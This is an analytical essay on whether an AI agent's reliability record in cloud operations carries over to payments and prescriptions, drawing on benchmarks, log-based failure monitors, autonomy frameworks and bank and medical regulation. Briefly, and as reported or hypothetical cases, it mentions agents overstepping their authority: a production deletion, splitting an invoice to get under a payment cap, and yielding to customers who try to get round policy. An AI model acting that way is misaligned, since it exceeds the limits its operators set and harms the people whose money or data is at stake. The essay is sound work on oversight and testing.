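Companies often give one model different tools and instructions for different jobs, and the choice of model seems to matter more than the software around it. Exgentic, a 2026 evaluation by Bandel and colleagues, ran five agent architectures and five models on six benchmarks without adapting the agents to each benchmark. According to *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026), the choice of model explained more of the variation in overall performance than architecture did, at least among closed-source models.

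Different jobs also share many skills. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, matched 43 agent benchmarks to a US government catalogue of occupations. The benchmarks covered 56.5% of their map of work domains but 85.4% of their map of skills, because activities such as finding information occur in most jobs. They add that people use software in many fields, so better programming skills could speed up other kinds of work too.

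A model's habits may also carry over from one domain to another. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that recent models break fewer rules and judge their own success rate better than older ones. They suggest that developers trained for this deliberately. A model that has learned to respect permissions on a server might well respect them in a payments system.

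The most attractive argument for generalising from cloud operations to finance is that a capable agent may take more care over a bank transfer than a restart because it knows the transfer is harder to undo. It would then make the fewest errors where errors do the most harm, and its cloud record would understate how safe it is with payments. The PocketOS deletion counts against relying on this, because the agent was running one of the leading models of the time, although a single case doesn't show how often such errors happen.

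The case for transfer combines claims about three things, which may carry over to different degrees:

- Task skill is how often the agent gets the job right, for example by matching an invoice to the correct order.
- Rule-following is whether it stays within its authority, for example by not splitting a $9,000 invoice into two payments to get under a $5,000 limit.
- Calibrated caution is whether its doubts match its errors, so that it asks for help with the payments it would otherwise get wrong.

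Suppose one agent would get 10% of invoices wrong but asks a person about 95% of those, so it pays 0.5% of all invoices wrongly. A second agent would get only 2% wrong but asks about 10% of those, so it pays 1.8% wrongly. The second agent is much better at the task but makes over three times as many uncaught errors.

### Task skill: similar rankings, different levels

Task skill is by far the best measured of the three. Patel and colleagues report that the rank correlations between Exgentic's benchmarks ranged from 0.32 to 0.85. A rank correlation measures how similarly two tests order the same agents. It is 1 if the order is identical, around 0 if the two orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. With n agents and no ties, the usual formula is:

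ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between an agent's two ranks. The table shows five invented agents and two possible rankings for payments.

| Agent | Rank in cloud operations | Rank in payments if ρ = 0.8 | Rank in payments if ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 4 |

A company that picked the best cloud agent would get the second-best payments agent in one case and the third-best in the other. Bandel and colleagues concluded that current architectures are optimised for particular kinds of task and don't generalise robustly. That conclusion seems fair for the low end of their range but a little harsh for the high end. Patel and colleagues, who criticise leaderboards, would regard 0.85 as high enough that their concern about unstable rankings wouldn't apply.

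METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared levels of skill instead of rankings. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, defines a model's time horizon as the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Using existing benchmarks, METR estimated horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more for software, mathematics and science questions, with doubling times of two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen or web pages were 40 to 100 times shorter but were growing about as fast. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software was doubling only about every 20 months.

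Models were improving at similar rates on most of these tasks, but their levels of performance differed widely. A fiftyfold gap is about 5.6 doublings, which would take nearly two years at four months per doubling. Part of the gap may have had little to do with reasoning. In one computer-use benchmark, 75% of the failures examined came from inaccurate mouse clicks. A finance agent that has to click through old banking software could make many mistakes even if it understood every invoice.

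METR calls the data in its 2025 comparison of domains noisy, and the time horizons it reported are now out of date. On its current page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that its software tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. It still relies on the 2025 comparison for other domains, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

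Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability improved much more slowly than accuracy across 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Their reliability score combines consistency, predictability and robustness to changes in conditions. It rose moderately on τ-bench, where agents serve simulated airline customers, and hardly at all on GAIA, where they answer questions by browsing the web and working with files.

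Researchers measured how consistent outcomes were by running each task five times and scoring it (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successes. Five successes or five failures score 1, while four successes and one failure score 0.36. All the models had low average scores, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models handled deliberate tool failures well, but many did worse when the instructions were merely reworded. This could matter for payments, since suppliers word their invoices differently.

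The survey *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (2025) distinguishes between frameworks that generalise and agents that generalise. A framework generalises if developers can use it to train a good agent for each domain, but an agent trained for one domain may still do badly in another. If a vendor has customers in both finance and cloud operations, that is evidence that its framework generalises. To support the claim that good behaviour transfers between the two domains, the vendor would have to show that a single unchanged agent did well in both.

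### Predicting failures from logs

A company might rely less on the agent's usual behaviour than on a monitor, a program that reads the agent's log and stops runs that are likely to fail. In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) tested whether such a monitor works in domains it was not trained on.

Three models attempted each task 50 times on three benchmarks, which covered customer service, software function calls and medical diagnosis. In AgentClinic, the medical benchmark, the agent questions a simulated patient, may order tests and then gives a diagnosis. A predictor converts each action and response into a list of numbers and learns to separate successful runs from failed ones. For each new task, it receives a few labelled runs, typically four successes and four failures, and classifies every other run by which group it resembles more.

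Gill and colleagues score the predictor by AUROC, which is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. (The 63% for Epic's sepsis model was an AUROC of 0.63.)

| Training data | Customer service | Function calls | Medical diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same benchmark | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| One or both of the other benchmarks | 0.76–0.82 | 0.75–0.78 | 0.62 |
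| All three benchmarks | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| None (random settings) | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.68 |

Gill and colleagues put the loss on unfamiliar benchmarks at 0.10 to 0.26, although the differences in their own results are at most about 0.18. Either way, a predictor trained only on other domains did worse than an untrained one that received the same examples. They therefore warn against applying a predictor to an unseen domain and expecting its performance to decline only gradually.

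The predictor worked much better across models than across domains. It averaged about 0.84 when trained on runs from two other models in the same domain, compared with roughly 0.86 when its training included the model under test. A cloud company could probably keep its monitor after switching models, but using that monitor in finance would be riskier.

The predictor reads the text of actions and responses, so it may simply have learned the vocabulary of customer service. Training it on all three benchmarks reduced its accuracy only slightly on each. These results don't show that agents fail in completely different ways in each domain. The remedy is to train the predictor on logs from the target domain as well, which again means testing the agent there first.

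Medical diagnosis was the hardest domain to predict, even with the right training. When Gill and colleagues stopped the agent from ordering tests, its success rate showed no confirmed drop in 62% to 83% of the scenarios, depending on the model. The agent could often reach the diagnosis from general medical knowledge, so its log was little help in predicting whether it would succeed. They left these scenarios out when they scored the predictor.

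In another test, the model gave its final diagnosis ten more times for each completed interview. For the three models in the main study, 17% to 34% of interviews produced a real mix of right and wrong diagnoses. In those cases, a monitor that reads only the interview cannot reliably predict whether the diagnosis will be right. The figure was 3% for a newer model, GPT-5.6-Terra, so this particular problem may be going away.

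### Rule-following depends on temptation

Rabanser and colleagues used an AI judge to check the τ-bench conversations for four kinds of violation: unauthorised changes, wrong amounts, failure to check a customer's identity, and giving in to customers who tried to get round the airline's policy. The newest models committed far fewer violations than older ones. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common kind, which should be relevant to finance teams. But these results come from a single domain, so they don't show whether the improvement in following rules carries over to others.

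An agent can respond to temptation the same way in two domains and still have different violation rates, because one domain may give it more opportunities to break a rule. Suppose that in 1% of cloud tasks the agent could finish faster by exceeding its permissions, and that it does so in 5% of those cases. It then commits one violation per 2,000 tasks. If 20% of payment tasks involve a similar conflict, such as an invoice slightly over the limit, the same 5% rate produces one violation per 100 tasks. Researchers comparing domains should therefore count violations per opportunity as well as per task.

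An agent can also follow a rule in a domain where it doesn't belong. In *When Do Prompt-Side Agent Playbooks Transfer?*, Lin, Sun and Zhang (2026) moved playbooks between airline, retail and telecom service. Playbooks are written procedures that a model distils from earlier runs and developers add to an agent's instructions. On average, a playbook raised success by a modest 1.72 percentage points more in its own domain than in the others (95% interval 0.25 to 2.97). Only one of 135 combinations of playbook, model and domain had an effect that remained significant after the strictest correction for multiple testing.

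One of their examples is more worrying than the average. A procedure for telecom complaints led an airline agent to send an unnecessary certificate, and the agent's success rate on that task fell from 62% to 12%. The researchers picked this task as an illustration, and the model was small, so the result doesn't show how often this happens. Still, the agent failed because it followed its instructions. A cloud team's rule to restart first and investigate later could do similar damage if someone copied it into a payments agent's instructions.

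Rules may transfer between domains more easily when software enforces them. Rodionov tested agents on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player must discover. The agent already had written guidance on when to reset a game. When a simple script took over that decision, the agent closed about 34% to 60% of its gap to an agent designed for these games, even though it had learned nothing new about the games. This is another reason to have the bank enforce the payment cap.

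### Calibrated caution has two parts

Rodionov's main experiment tested a simple form of caution by instructing one version of the agent to stop and report when it met difficulty or uncertainty. A script, not a person, answered these reports by reminding the agent of its goal and telling it to carry on. Rodionov used the same agent, unchanged, in three environments. The instruction raised average scores on ARC-AGI-3 by 1.4 to 7.3 percentage points and helped in seven of eight comparisons on a set of mazes. Its effects were small and mixed on Terminal-Bench, a set of practical command-line tasks that is the closest of the three environments to cloud operations.

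This is some evidence that a general habit of pausing can help in unrelated settings. But the agent also used more computation, which may explain part of the improvement. The scores measure success at games and tasks, so they don't show whether the pauses prevented harmful actions.

A payments agent that habitually pauses must also pause at the right moments. Rabanser and colleagues split this ability into calibration and discrimination. A well-calibrated agent is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. An agent that reports 99% confidence in every payment and gets 1% wrong is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence reports don't help anyone find the wrong payments. Finding them takes discrimination, which Rabanser and colleagues measure by AUROC, or how often the agent is more confident about a success than about a failure.

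Suppose an agent gets 1% of payments wrong and refers the 5% it is least sure of to a person. It refers about 5% of its errors if its AUROC is 0.5, the same as choosing at random, and all of them if its AUROC is 1.

Calibration has improved in recent models on both τ-bench and GAIA. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse. Because the same 15 models were tested on both benchmarks, this is fairly direct evidence that calibration carries over better than discrimination, the part of caution an agent needs to know when to ask. The comparison is imperfect because the software around the models differed between the benchmarks.

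The researchers also asked for the agent's confidence only after it had finished. An agent that admits to doubts about a payment it has already made is much less useful than one that asks first. They did not compare how careful agents were with reversible and irreversible actions, so their study leaves the most attractive part of the case for transfer untested. A future study could test it by giving an agent the same task with and without a working undo tool, and counting how often it checks its information or asks for approval.

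### Why benchmark correlations are weak evidence about harm

The rank correlation between two domains can be high even when agents make many more errors in one than in the other. Suppose five agents have error rates of 0.2%, 0.4%, 0.6%, 0.8% and 1% in cloud operations, and ten times those rates in payments. The rank correlation is 1, but even the best agent gets 2% of payments wrong, which is above the finance team's break-even rate of 0.56%. The correlation can also be low when error rates barely change. If all five agents had error rates between 1.00% and 1.04% in both domains, their order could reverse, giving a correlation of −1.

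The correlation also depends on which agents the researchers include. If they compare models from 2024 with models from 2026, the newer ones will probably do better on most benchmarks, which raises the correlation. A company choosing among three current models would learn little from that correlation.

Faulty benchmarks push correlations down. If r₁ and r₂ are the correlations that each benchmark would have with an equally good repeat of itself, then roughly:

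observed correlation = true correlation × √(r₁ × r₂)

If the scores on two benchmarks each have a reliability of 0.6 (r₁ = r₂ = 0.6), a true correlation of 0.9 between them would appear as only 0.54. Such measurement noise is a realistic concern, because 24 of the 50 original airline tasks in τ-bench contained errors and Rabanser and colleagues had to exclude them. Some of Exgentic's low correlations could reflect this kind of noise, so they don't prove that agents behave unpredictably in new domains.

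Benchmarks also over-represent work that is easy to check. Wang and colleagues found that agent benchmarks concentrate on computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US employment, while management makes up 1.4% of the benchmark examples and legal work 0.3%. They suggest that developers prefer tasks whose results are easy to verify. METR notes that its comparison mostly leaves out the key skills of managers and nurses. A strong correlation between two easily checked domains would be poor evidence about a third where it takes months to find out whether the agent was right.

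Correlating success rates is also the wrong way to test whether harm in one domain predicts harm in another, because an agent that gives up on an invoice and one that pays a fraudster both fail the task. METR's horizons describe tasks on which a model fails half the time, but a company that wants an agent to pay invoices without supervision cares about failures as rare as 1 in 100. METR explains that measuring horizons at 99% reliability would require many more tasks, which would have to be very short. Even if an agent behaved identically in both domains, premises 3 to 5 could still be false.

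A more direct test would be to give one agent equivalent permissions in simulated cloud, payment and prescribing work, and count its violations per opportunity and the errors it failed to flag. Researchers would need about 4,700 opportunities in each domain to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a violation rate of 0.5% from one of 1%. They could simulate that many without risking anyone's money or health, but the result would only be E1 evidence.

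## How to qualify a comparison between domains

A company that cites its agent's record in cloud operations has to say what that record supports, and so far each company uses its own terms. In a September 2026 working draft open for comment, Hsu and colleagues propose a standard form for finance, the Agent Reliability Profile. Hsu is a former acting head of the US regulator for national banks. Filling in the form once for cloud operations and once for payments shows that the claims for the two domains have little in common.

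### The claim in an Agent Reliability Profile

A Profile covers one deployment, D, which is a particular model version with its tools, settings, credentials and hosting, under a named owner. It doesn't cover a vendor, a product or a model in general. The operating boundary of D is:

S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

T is the autonomy tier, from T0 to T4. O is the operational design domain, a term from automated driving, and covers the use case, data, customers, jurisdiction and consequences of failure. A⁺ and A⁻ are the classes of action the agent may and may not take. C is the control envelope, meaning the spending caps, logs, approval steps and other limits around the agent. The institution claims only that the agent functions reliably inside this boundary.

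For the invented agents, the entries might look like this:

| | Cloud agent | Payments agent |
|---|---|---|
| T | T3: handles the whole task, asks when uncertain | T3 |
| O | One company's web services | The same company's invoices from existing suppliers |
| A⁺ | Restart services, roll back recent deployments | Read invoices, match them to orders, pay up to $5,000 |
| A⁻ | Delete storage, change permissions | Add suppliers, change bank details, pay more than $5,000 |
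| C | Monitoring, on-call engineers, old versions kept | Cap enforced by the bank, overnight hold, random audits |

Of the five entries, only the tier is the same, so saying that the agent "works at T3" leaves out the four that differ.

Hsu and colleagues list 52 candidate use cases in finance, with IT incident response and payment exceptions as separate entries. A bank that moved an agent from one to the other would therefore need a new claim about the agent's autonomy, even if it used the same model.

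Each part of the claim can be false. The agent may continue with a case outside its domain, its credentials may allow actions on the prohibited list, or a control may exist in a policy document but not in the running software. The tier can be wrong too. If a T2 agent's log shows that reviewers approve everything by reflex, Hsu and colleagues reclassify the agent as T3, whatever its settings require.

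The Profile also contains minimum conditions, called floors. Failing any one of them blocks the Profile, however good the average performance is. An agent that processed 10,000 invoices correctly but tried once to pay an unlisted account could fail on that attempt alone.

### Twelve classes of action

The action classes range from reading data to creating other agents, and are graded by how hard the actions are to undo and how much they can affect.

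| Class | Example | How hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| A1 Read | Look up transactions | Nothing to undo |
| A2 Analyse | Reconcile accounts in memory | Nothing to undo |
| A3 Draft for a person | Write an email for someone to send | Fully reversible |
| A4 Recommend | Suggest how to close a case | Fully reversible |
| A5 Write internal records | Add a case note | Reversible |
| A6 Commit internally | Merge code, close a case | Semi-reversible |
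| A7 Communicate externally | Notify a customer | Hard to reverse |
| A8 Transact within bounds | Block a card | Partially reversible |
| A9 Move funds | Release a payment | Irreversible |
| A10 File with a regulator | Report suspicious activity | Irreversible, with legal effect |
| A11 Change access or infrastructure | Deploy to production | Irreversible, amplifies risk |
| A12 Delegate | Give credentials to another agent | Amplifies risk |

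The classes are useful for matching similar actions across domains, but how an action can be undone is a better guide to its reversibility than its class number. Rolling back a deployment changes what runs in production, so it probably belongs in A11, two classes above moving funds. Yet an engineer can usually redeploy the version that the agent removed, while a company can't take back a settled payment. The higher class therefore doesn't show that a cloud agent has passed a harder test than one that moves funds.

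A prescription renewal fits none of the classes well. Hsu and colleagues write that their approach could apply outside finance but that experts in each field would have to work out the details, above all the operational design domain.

### Who tested the claim, and what ends it

A Profile has one of three assurance levels:

1. At Level 1 (asserted), the institution compiles the Profile from its own documents and settings, and nobody runs a test.
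2. At Level 2 (validated), the institution tests the agent in its own environment.
3. At Level 3 (verified), a qualified independent assessor runs the tests there.

The tier, domain, action classes and controls each get a level, and the headline level is the lowest of the four. If the company only described the domain, the Profile is Level 1, even if an assessor verified the other three. A separate flag marks results from a shared test environment, which can be compared between institutions but are less informative about behaviour in production.

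A claim gets an assurance level based on who tested it and an evidence grade based on how demanding the test was. For example, an independent assessor who tests an agent only on simulated invoices produces a Level 3 Profile with E1 evidence about losses.

A Profile also expires. In the two worked examples by Hsu and colleagues, it lasts a month at most. Some changes ordinarily void it sooner:

- a new domain
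- a more consequential class of action
- the loss of a critical control
- new access or a new owner
- new routes for delegating work between agents
- a change to the model or surrounding software that could alter the tested behaviour

Moving the cloud agent to payments would void its Profile on the first ground alone. The draft's example of a payments agent is also cautious, since the agent works at T2 on payment exceptions and is prohibited from moving funds.

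### Five criteria for how much autonomy to allow

A Profile records the authority an institution has chosen, but not whether the choice was sensible. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, offers a rule for choosing. He wrote it for software security, where AI models now write, defend and attack code. The rule has five levels of autonomy. L0 is fully manual. At L1 the machine advises, and at L2 a person approves each action. At L3 the machine acts within limits set beforehand, while a person audits a sample of its work and can stop it. L4 is fully autonomous.

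Five criteria determine the highest permitted level. The table applies them to the running examples, and so extends Ghanem's rule beyond the field he wrote it for.

| | Cloud rollback | Supplier payment | Prescription renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence of an error | Usually low | Up to $5,000 | Possible injury |
| Reversibility | High while the old version exists | Low after settlement | None for a dose already taken |
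| Time-criticality | High during an outage | Low | Varies |
| Verifiability by an independent check | High | High for matching documents, low for forgery | Low for the patient's outcome |
| Adversarial exposure | Usually low | High, since outsiders write the invoices | Moderate |
| Highest level | L3 | L2, or L1 if the bank details are new | L1, or L2 with a good independent check |

Changing the action can raise the level without any improvement in the agent. Suppose the company limits the agent to small payments to known suppliers, uses ordinary software to match each one to an order, and holds it overnight so that software can cancel it. The payment then meets three of Ghanem's four conditions for L4 (low consequence, high reversibility and high verifiability) and fails only on adversarial exposure, which is enough for L3 under his rule.

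Verifiability counts only if the check is independent of the agent, and Ghanem proposes a way to measure this:

ρ = checker's miss rate on the agent's own errors / checker's miss rate on errors from elsewhere

Suppose a second AI model checking an agent's payments misses 10% of the errors that auditors plant but 40% of the agent's own. Then ρ is 4. If the agent gets 1% of payments wrong, 0.4% of all payments are errors that get through, not the 0.1% that the planted errors would suggest. Planting errors is still a good way to test a checker, but a team should also include some of the agent's own past mistakes.

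### An authorisation for each workflow

The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook written with the consultancy Capgemini, addresses the same topic from a manager's perspective. Its central document is an authorisation profile for one agent in one workflow, so an agent used in two workflows needs two profiles. Each profile includes a register of consequential events. For a supplier payment, the register would record why the action matters, whether anyone can reverse it, what check comes first, who approves it and whom to call if something goes wrong.

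The agent starts in a sandbox, then goes live with conservative limits. To get more authority, it must pass a "promotion gate", which requires new evidence and a new signature. Under the playbook, when one agent calls another, the second agent may do only what both agents' profiles allow. For example, a cloud agent with no authority over money can't cause a payment by calling a payments agent.

All three frameworks tie authority to a particular use rather than to a model, treat reversibility as central, require new evidence before authority grows, and warn that human approval can become a formality. This agreement is reassuring, but the frameworks draw on some of the same standards and research, so it is weaker evidence than three independent findings would be.

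None of the three frameworks comes with evidence that its method reduces harm, so each is E0 as a complete framework. Hsu and colleagues list as open questions whether two reviewers would classify the same agent the same way, and which measures in a Profile best predict real incidents. Ghanem lets each organisation decide what counts as "low" or "high", and presents his central claims as hypotheses for others to test. The World Economic Forum built its playbook from workshops and interviews and expects to revise it. A company can use all three to organise its evidence, but filling in the forms does not replace that evidence.

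### A checklist for reporting a record

The five premises of the transfer argument determine what a reader needs to know about a record from another domain. The last column shows what the hypothetical cloud team would report, with its 1,000 actions now split into 900 restarts and 100 rollbacks.

| Item | Premise | Reason to report it | Cloud record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action class | 2, 3, 5 | Errors, undo and cost depend on the action | Restarts: 4 errors in 900. Rollbacks: 6 in 100 |
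| Authority used | 2 | A permission the agent never used is untested | Both permissions used |
| Case mix | 2 | An average can hide a high error rate on hard cases | 90% routine, 10% hard |
| Undo method and window | 3 | Low harm may be due to recovery, not to the agent | Old version restored, while it is kept |
| Outcome delay | 4 | A clean record means little before errors can surface | Minutes; corrupted data could take weeks |
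| Loss measure | 5 | Readers need to know whose losses count, and whether a rare large loss is missing | About $200 per error, the company's own losses only |
| Human involvement | 1, 3, 4 | People may have prevented or repaired the harm | No prior approval; engineers on call |
| Number of actions | 1 | Few actions can't rule out rare errors | 1,000 in one month |
| Evidence grade | 1 | A simulation supports a weaker claim than live use | E3, with no comparison group |

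The report should also give the agent's version and the dates, since a later update may behave differently.

People are most likely to leave out how much of its authority an agent used. An agent allowed to pay up to $5,000 may spend six months paying only invoices under $200. Its record is then evidence only about small payments, even though the company never lowered the limit.

The first row shows that the agent got 6 of its 100 cloud rollbacks wrong. That is below the break-even rate of 8.3% for unreviewed cloud actions, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 13%, so the team can't yet be confident that rollbacks are better left unreviewed. This wasn't visible in the overall cloud error rate of 1% because most of the actions were restarts.

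### Rewriting the claim

A salesperson might summarise the record like this: "The agent is safe at full autonomy, so it is ready for payments and prescriptions." A version that the evidence supports is longer:

> In one month, the agent restarted one company's web services 900 times and rolled back deployments 100 times, without approval for each action. Engineers found four wrong restarts and six wrong rollbacks within minutes and reversed all ten. Each error cost the company about $200. The record supports unreviewed restarts under the same controls and, less strongly, unreviewed rollbacks. The agent has not made payments or renewed prescriptions, so its error rate, the chance of recovering from errors and the size of the losses are unknown for those tasks.

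The revised claim omits "safe" because the team measured errors and losses, and readers can decide whether they were low enough. It also omits "full autonomy" because the agent had two permissions and a team of engineers supporting it. A company that wants a shorter sentence for a slide could write that the agent "restarted services reliably in our cloud, and we are now testing it on payments".

Some of what the cloud team learned may still be useful to the finance team:

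| May carry over, with a quick check | Has to be measured afresh |
|---|---|
| Tool-call accuracy: the agent picks the right tool and fills in the fields correctly | How often it pays the wrong account or amount |
| How it copes when a tool fails | Whether it asks for help with the payments it would get wrong |
| Whether the log is complete and the off switch works | How many wrong payments people notice, and how soon |
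| Known failure modes, such as trusting old records | How much money the company recovers |

Even tool-call accuracy needs the quick check. An agent that always enters the right server name may still put an amount in euros into a field for dollars, and the payment software will accept it.

### A staged trial for payments

The finance team can measure the items in the right-hand column without starting at full authority. Each stage adds one source of risk.

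1. Replay. The agent processes last year's invoices, including known frauds, and the team compares its decisions with what happened (E2).
2. Shadow mode. The agent works on live invoices with the payment tool disconnected, and auditors thoroughly check a random sample of its proposed payments.
3. Approval. The agent prepares payments and a person releases them. The team adds wrong payments to the queue to measure how many the reviewers catch.
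4. Narrow autonomy. The agent pays up to $500 to suppliers whose bank details haven't changed. Payments wait overnight, the bank enforces a total of $5,000 a day, and random audits continue.
5. Expansion. The team widens one permission at a time. If there are enough invoices, it assigns them at random to the agent or to staff and compares the losses (E4).

The team should choose the sample size for Stage 2 in advance, because a team that keeps adding payments until the result looks good will sometimes pass an agent that should have failed. The break-even error rate for supplier payments was 0.56%. To be 95% confident that the agent's rate is lower, the team needs about 540 checked payments if none is wrong, 850 if one is wrong and 1,130 if two are.

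In stage 4, the most that the company can lose before anyone notices a problem is roughly:

maximum loss = daily cap × days until someone notices

With a daily cap of $5,000 and audits that find problems within two days, the company could lose up to $10,000 plus fees. If it waits 30 days for suppliers to complain, it could lose up to $150,000. Faster audits therefore let the company set a higher cap for the same risk.

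A clinic could follow the same order, but it would learn little from the first three stages about what happens to patients. In stage 4, it could limit renewals to a short supply and phone each patient after a week. That would catch early side effects and some misunderstandings, but not a stroke two years later.

### What the rules require

US bank regulators have published a principle that is almost right for comparing domains, but their guidance formally excludes agents. The Federal Reserve issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, jointly with two other federal agencies on 17 April. The guidance warns that using a model beyond its intended purpose adds uncertainty and risk, and recommends considering further analysis of the new use and reviewing the existing controls. It also notes that even a sound model with accurate outputs can be risky if someone misapplies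 it.

A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance as "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore applies when a bank reuses a statistical credit model for a new kind of loan, but if the bank moves a language-model agent from servers to payments, the footnote leaves the choice of controls to the bank's own risk management. The Federal Reserve aims the guidance mainly at banks with over $30 billion in assets, and non-compliance doesn't in itself lead to supervisory criticism.

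The gap has begun to narrow. The OCC (2026), the regulator that Hsu used to lead, announced that the agencies would ask for information on banks' use of agentic AI. In October, US regulators were asking banks what limits they place on agents, who approves the agents' actions and how to shut the agents down, according to unnamed sources cited in Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). On 4 November the OCC issued a framework for examiners that covers generative and agentic AI. The National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* reports that examiners may consider what a bank has authorised a system to do and whether the bank can reverse harmful actions. The framework creates no new requirements, so a bank still has no official test to pass before moving an agent to payments.

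Singapore's approach is more prescriptive about controls. In July 2026, its monetary authority and industry partners published a reference model, described by Hsu and colleagues, in which software checks an agent's identity, authority and risk limits before each action. Such checks can keep an agent within a $5,000 limit, but they can't show whether that limit is appropriate.

Medical-device law ties evidence more closely to a particular use. The US regulation 21 CFR 801.4 defines a device's intended use by the objective intent of whoever is legally responsible for its labelling. For devices that reach the market through the common 510(k) route, 21 CFR 807.81 requires a new submission for a major change to that use. An intended use can be narrow. The FDA authorised the eye-screening system IDx-DR for adults with diabetes who had no earlier diagnosis of diabetic eye disease, and for use with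 one model of camera. Good results in that group wouldn't entitle the maker to market it for detecting glaucoma.

More autonomy can also change a product's legal category. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act excludes some software from its definition of a device if the software gives recommendations to a health professional who can independently review the basis for them. Software that renews a prescription by itself involves no such professional. A product's legal category doesn't determine whether the FDA will take enforcement action, and the agency has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene in Utah.

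### The cost of fresh evidence

The obvious objection is that starting again in every domain takes too much work. If each of the 540 checks in stage 2 takes 15 minutes, the sample takes 135 hours. A bank that did this every month for all 52 use cases would need about 84,000 hours a year, or about 47 full-time staff. It would also lose whatever the agents could have saved in the meantime.

According to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*, the FDIC, which insures US bank deposits, has asked how its examiners can tell unsafe adoption of technology from properly controlled experiments, and has acknowledged that banks may need room to run pilots.

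Generalising without evidence is also risky, because results can weaken even within one domain. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) discusses a study of more than 100,000 software developers in which autonomous coding agents raised the number of code changes by 180% but the number of releases by only 30%. These figures measure output, not harm, but a software company that had planned for 180% more releases would have greatly overestimated the increase.

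Pooling evidence can reduce the testing each agent needs. Many banks build their agents on a shared internal platform, and Hsu and colleagues propose testing the platform's limits once. If an assessor verifies that no agent on the platform can exceed its spending cap, the bank can rely on that result for each new agent and test only what is specific to that agent. But if the claim about the platform fails, every Profile that relies on it becomes void at once.

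Companies that use the same agent for the same kind of payment could also pool their samples. Ten companies would then need to check only 54 payments each. But suppose the agent gets 0.2% of payments wrong at nine of them and 3% at the tenth, whose supplier records are disorganised. The average is 0.48%, which is below the break-even rate, so the pooled sample could pass while the tenth company loses money. Each company therefore needs at least a small sample of its own, and should compare its case mix with the others'.

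Narrow permissions save even more, because a company with less at stake needs less evidence. If a lower payment cap reduces the average loss from $3,000 to $600, the break-even rate rises from 0.56% to 2.8%, and the company needs about 108 error-free payments instead of 540. Checking 108 payments takes 27 hours. The company can let the agent start on small payments within weeks and collect evidence for larger ones while it works.

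Neither reply helps a small clinic much. If its threshold is one wrong renewal in 300, it needs about 900 error-free renewals, which would take 45 weeks at 20 a week. The vendor will probably have changed the model by then. Pooling records with other clinics would be faster, but capping the number of tablets limits the harm from a wrong drug less reliably than capping dollars limits the loss from a wrong payment. Until the pooled record is large enough, the clinic is better off having a clinician approve each renewal, which is not much work at 20 a week.
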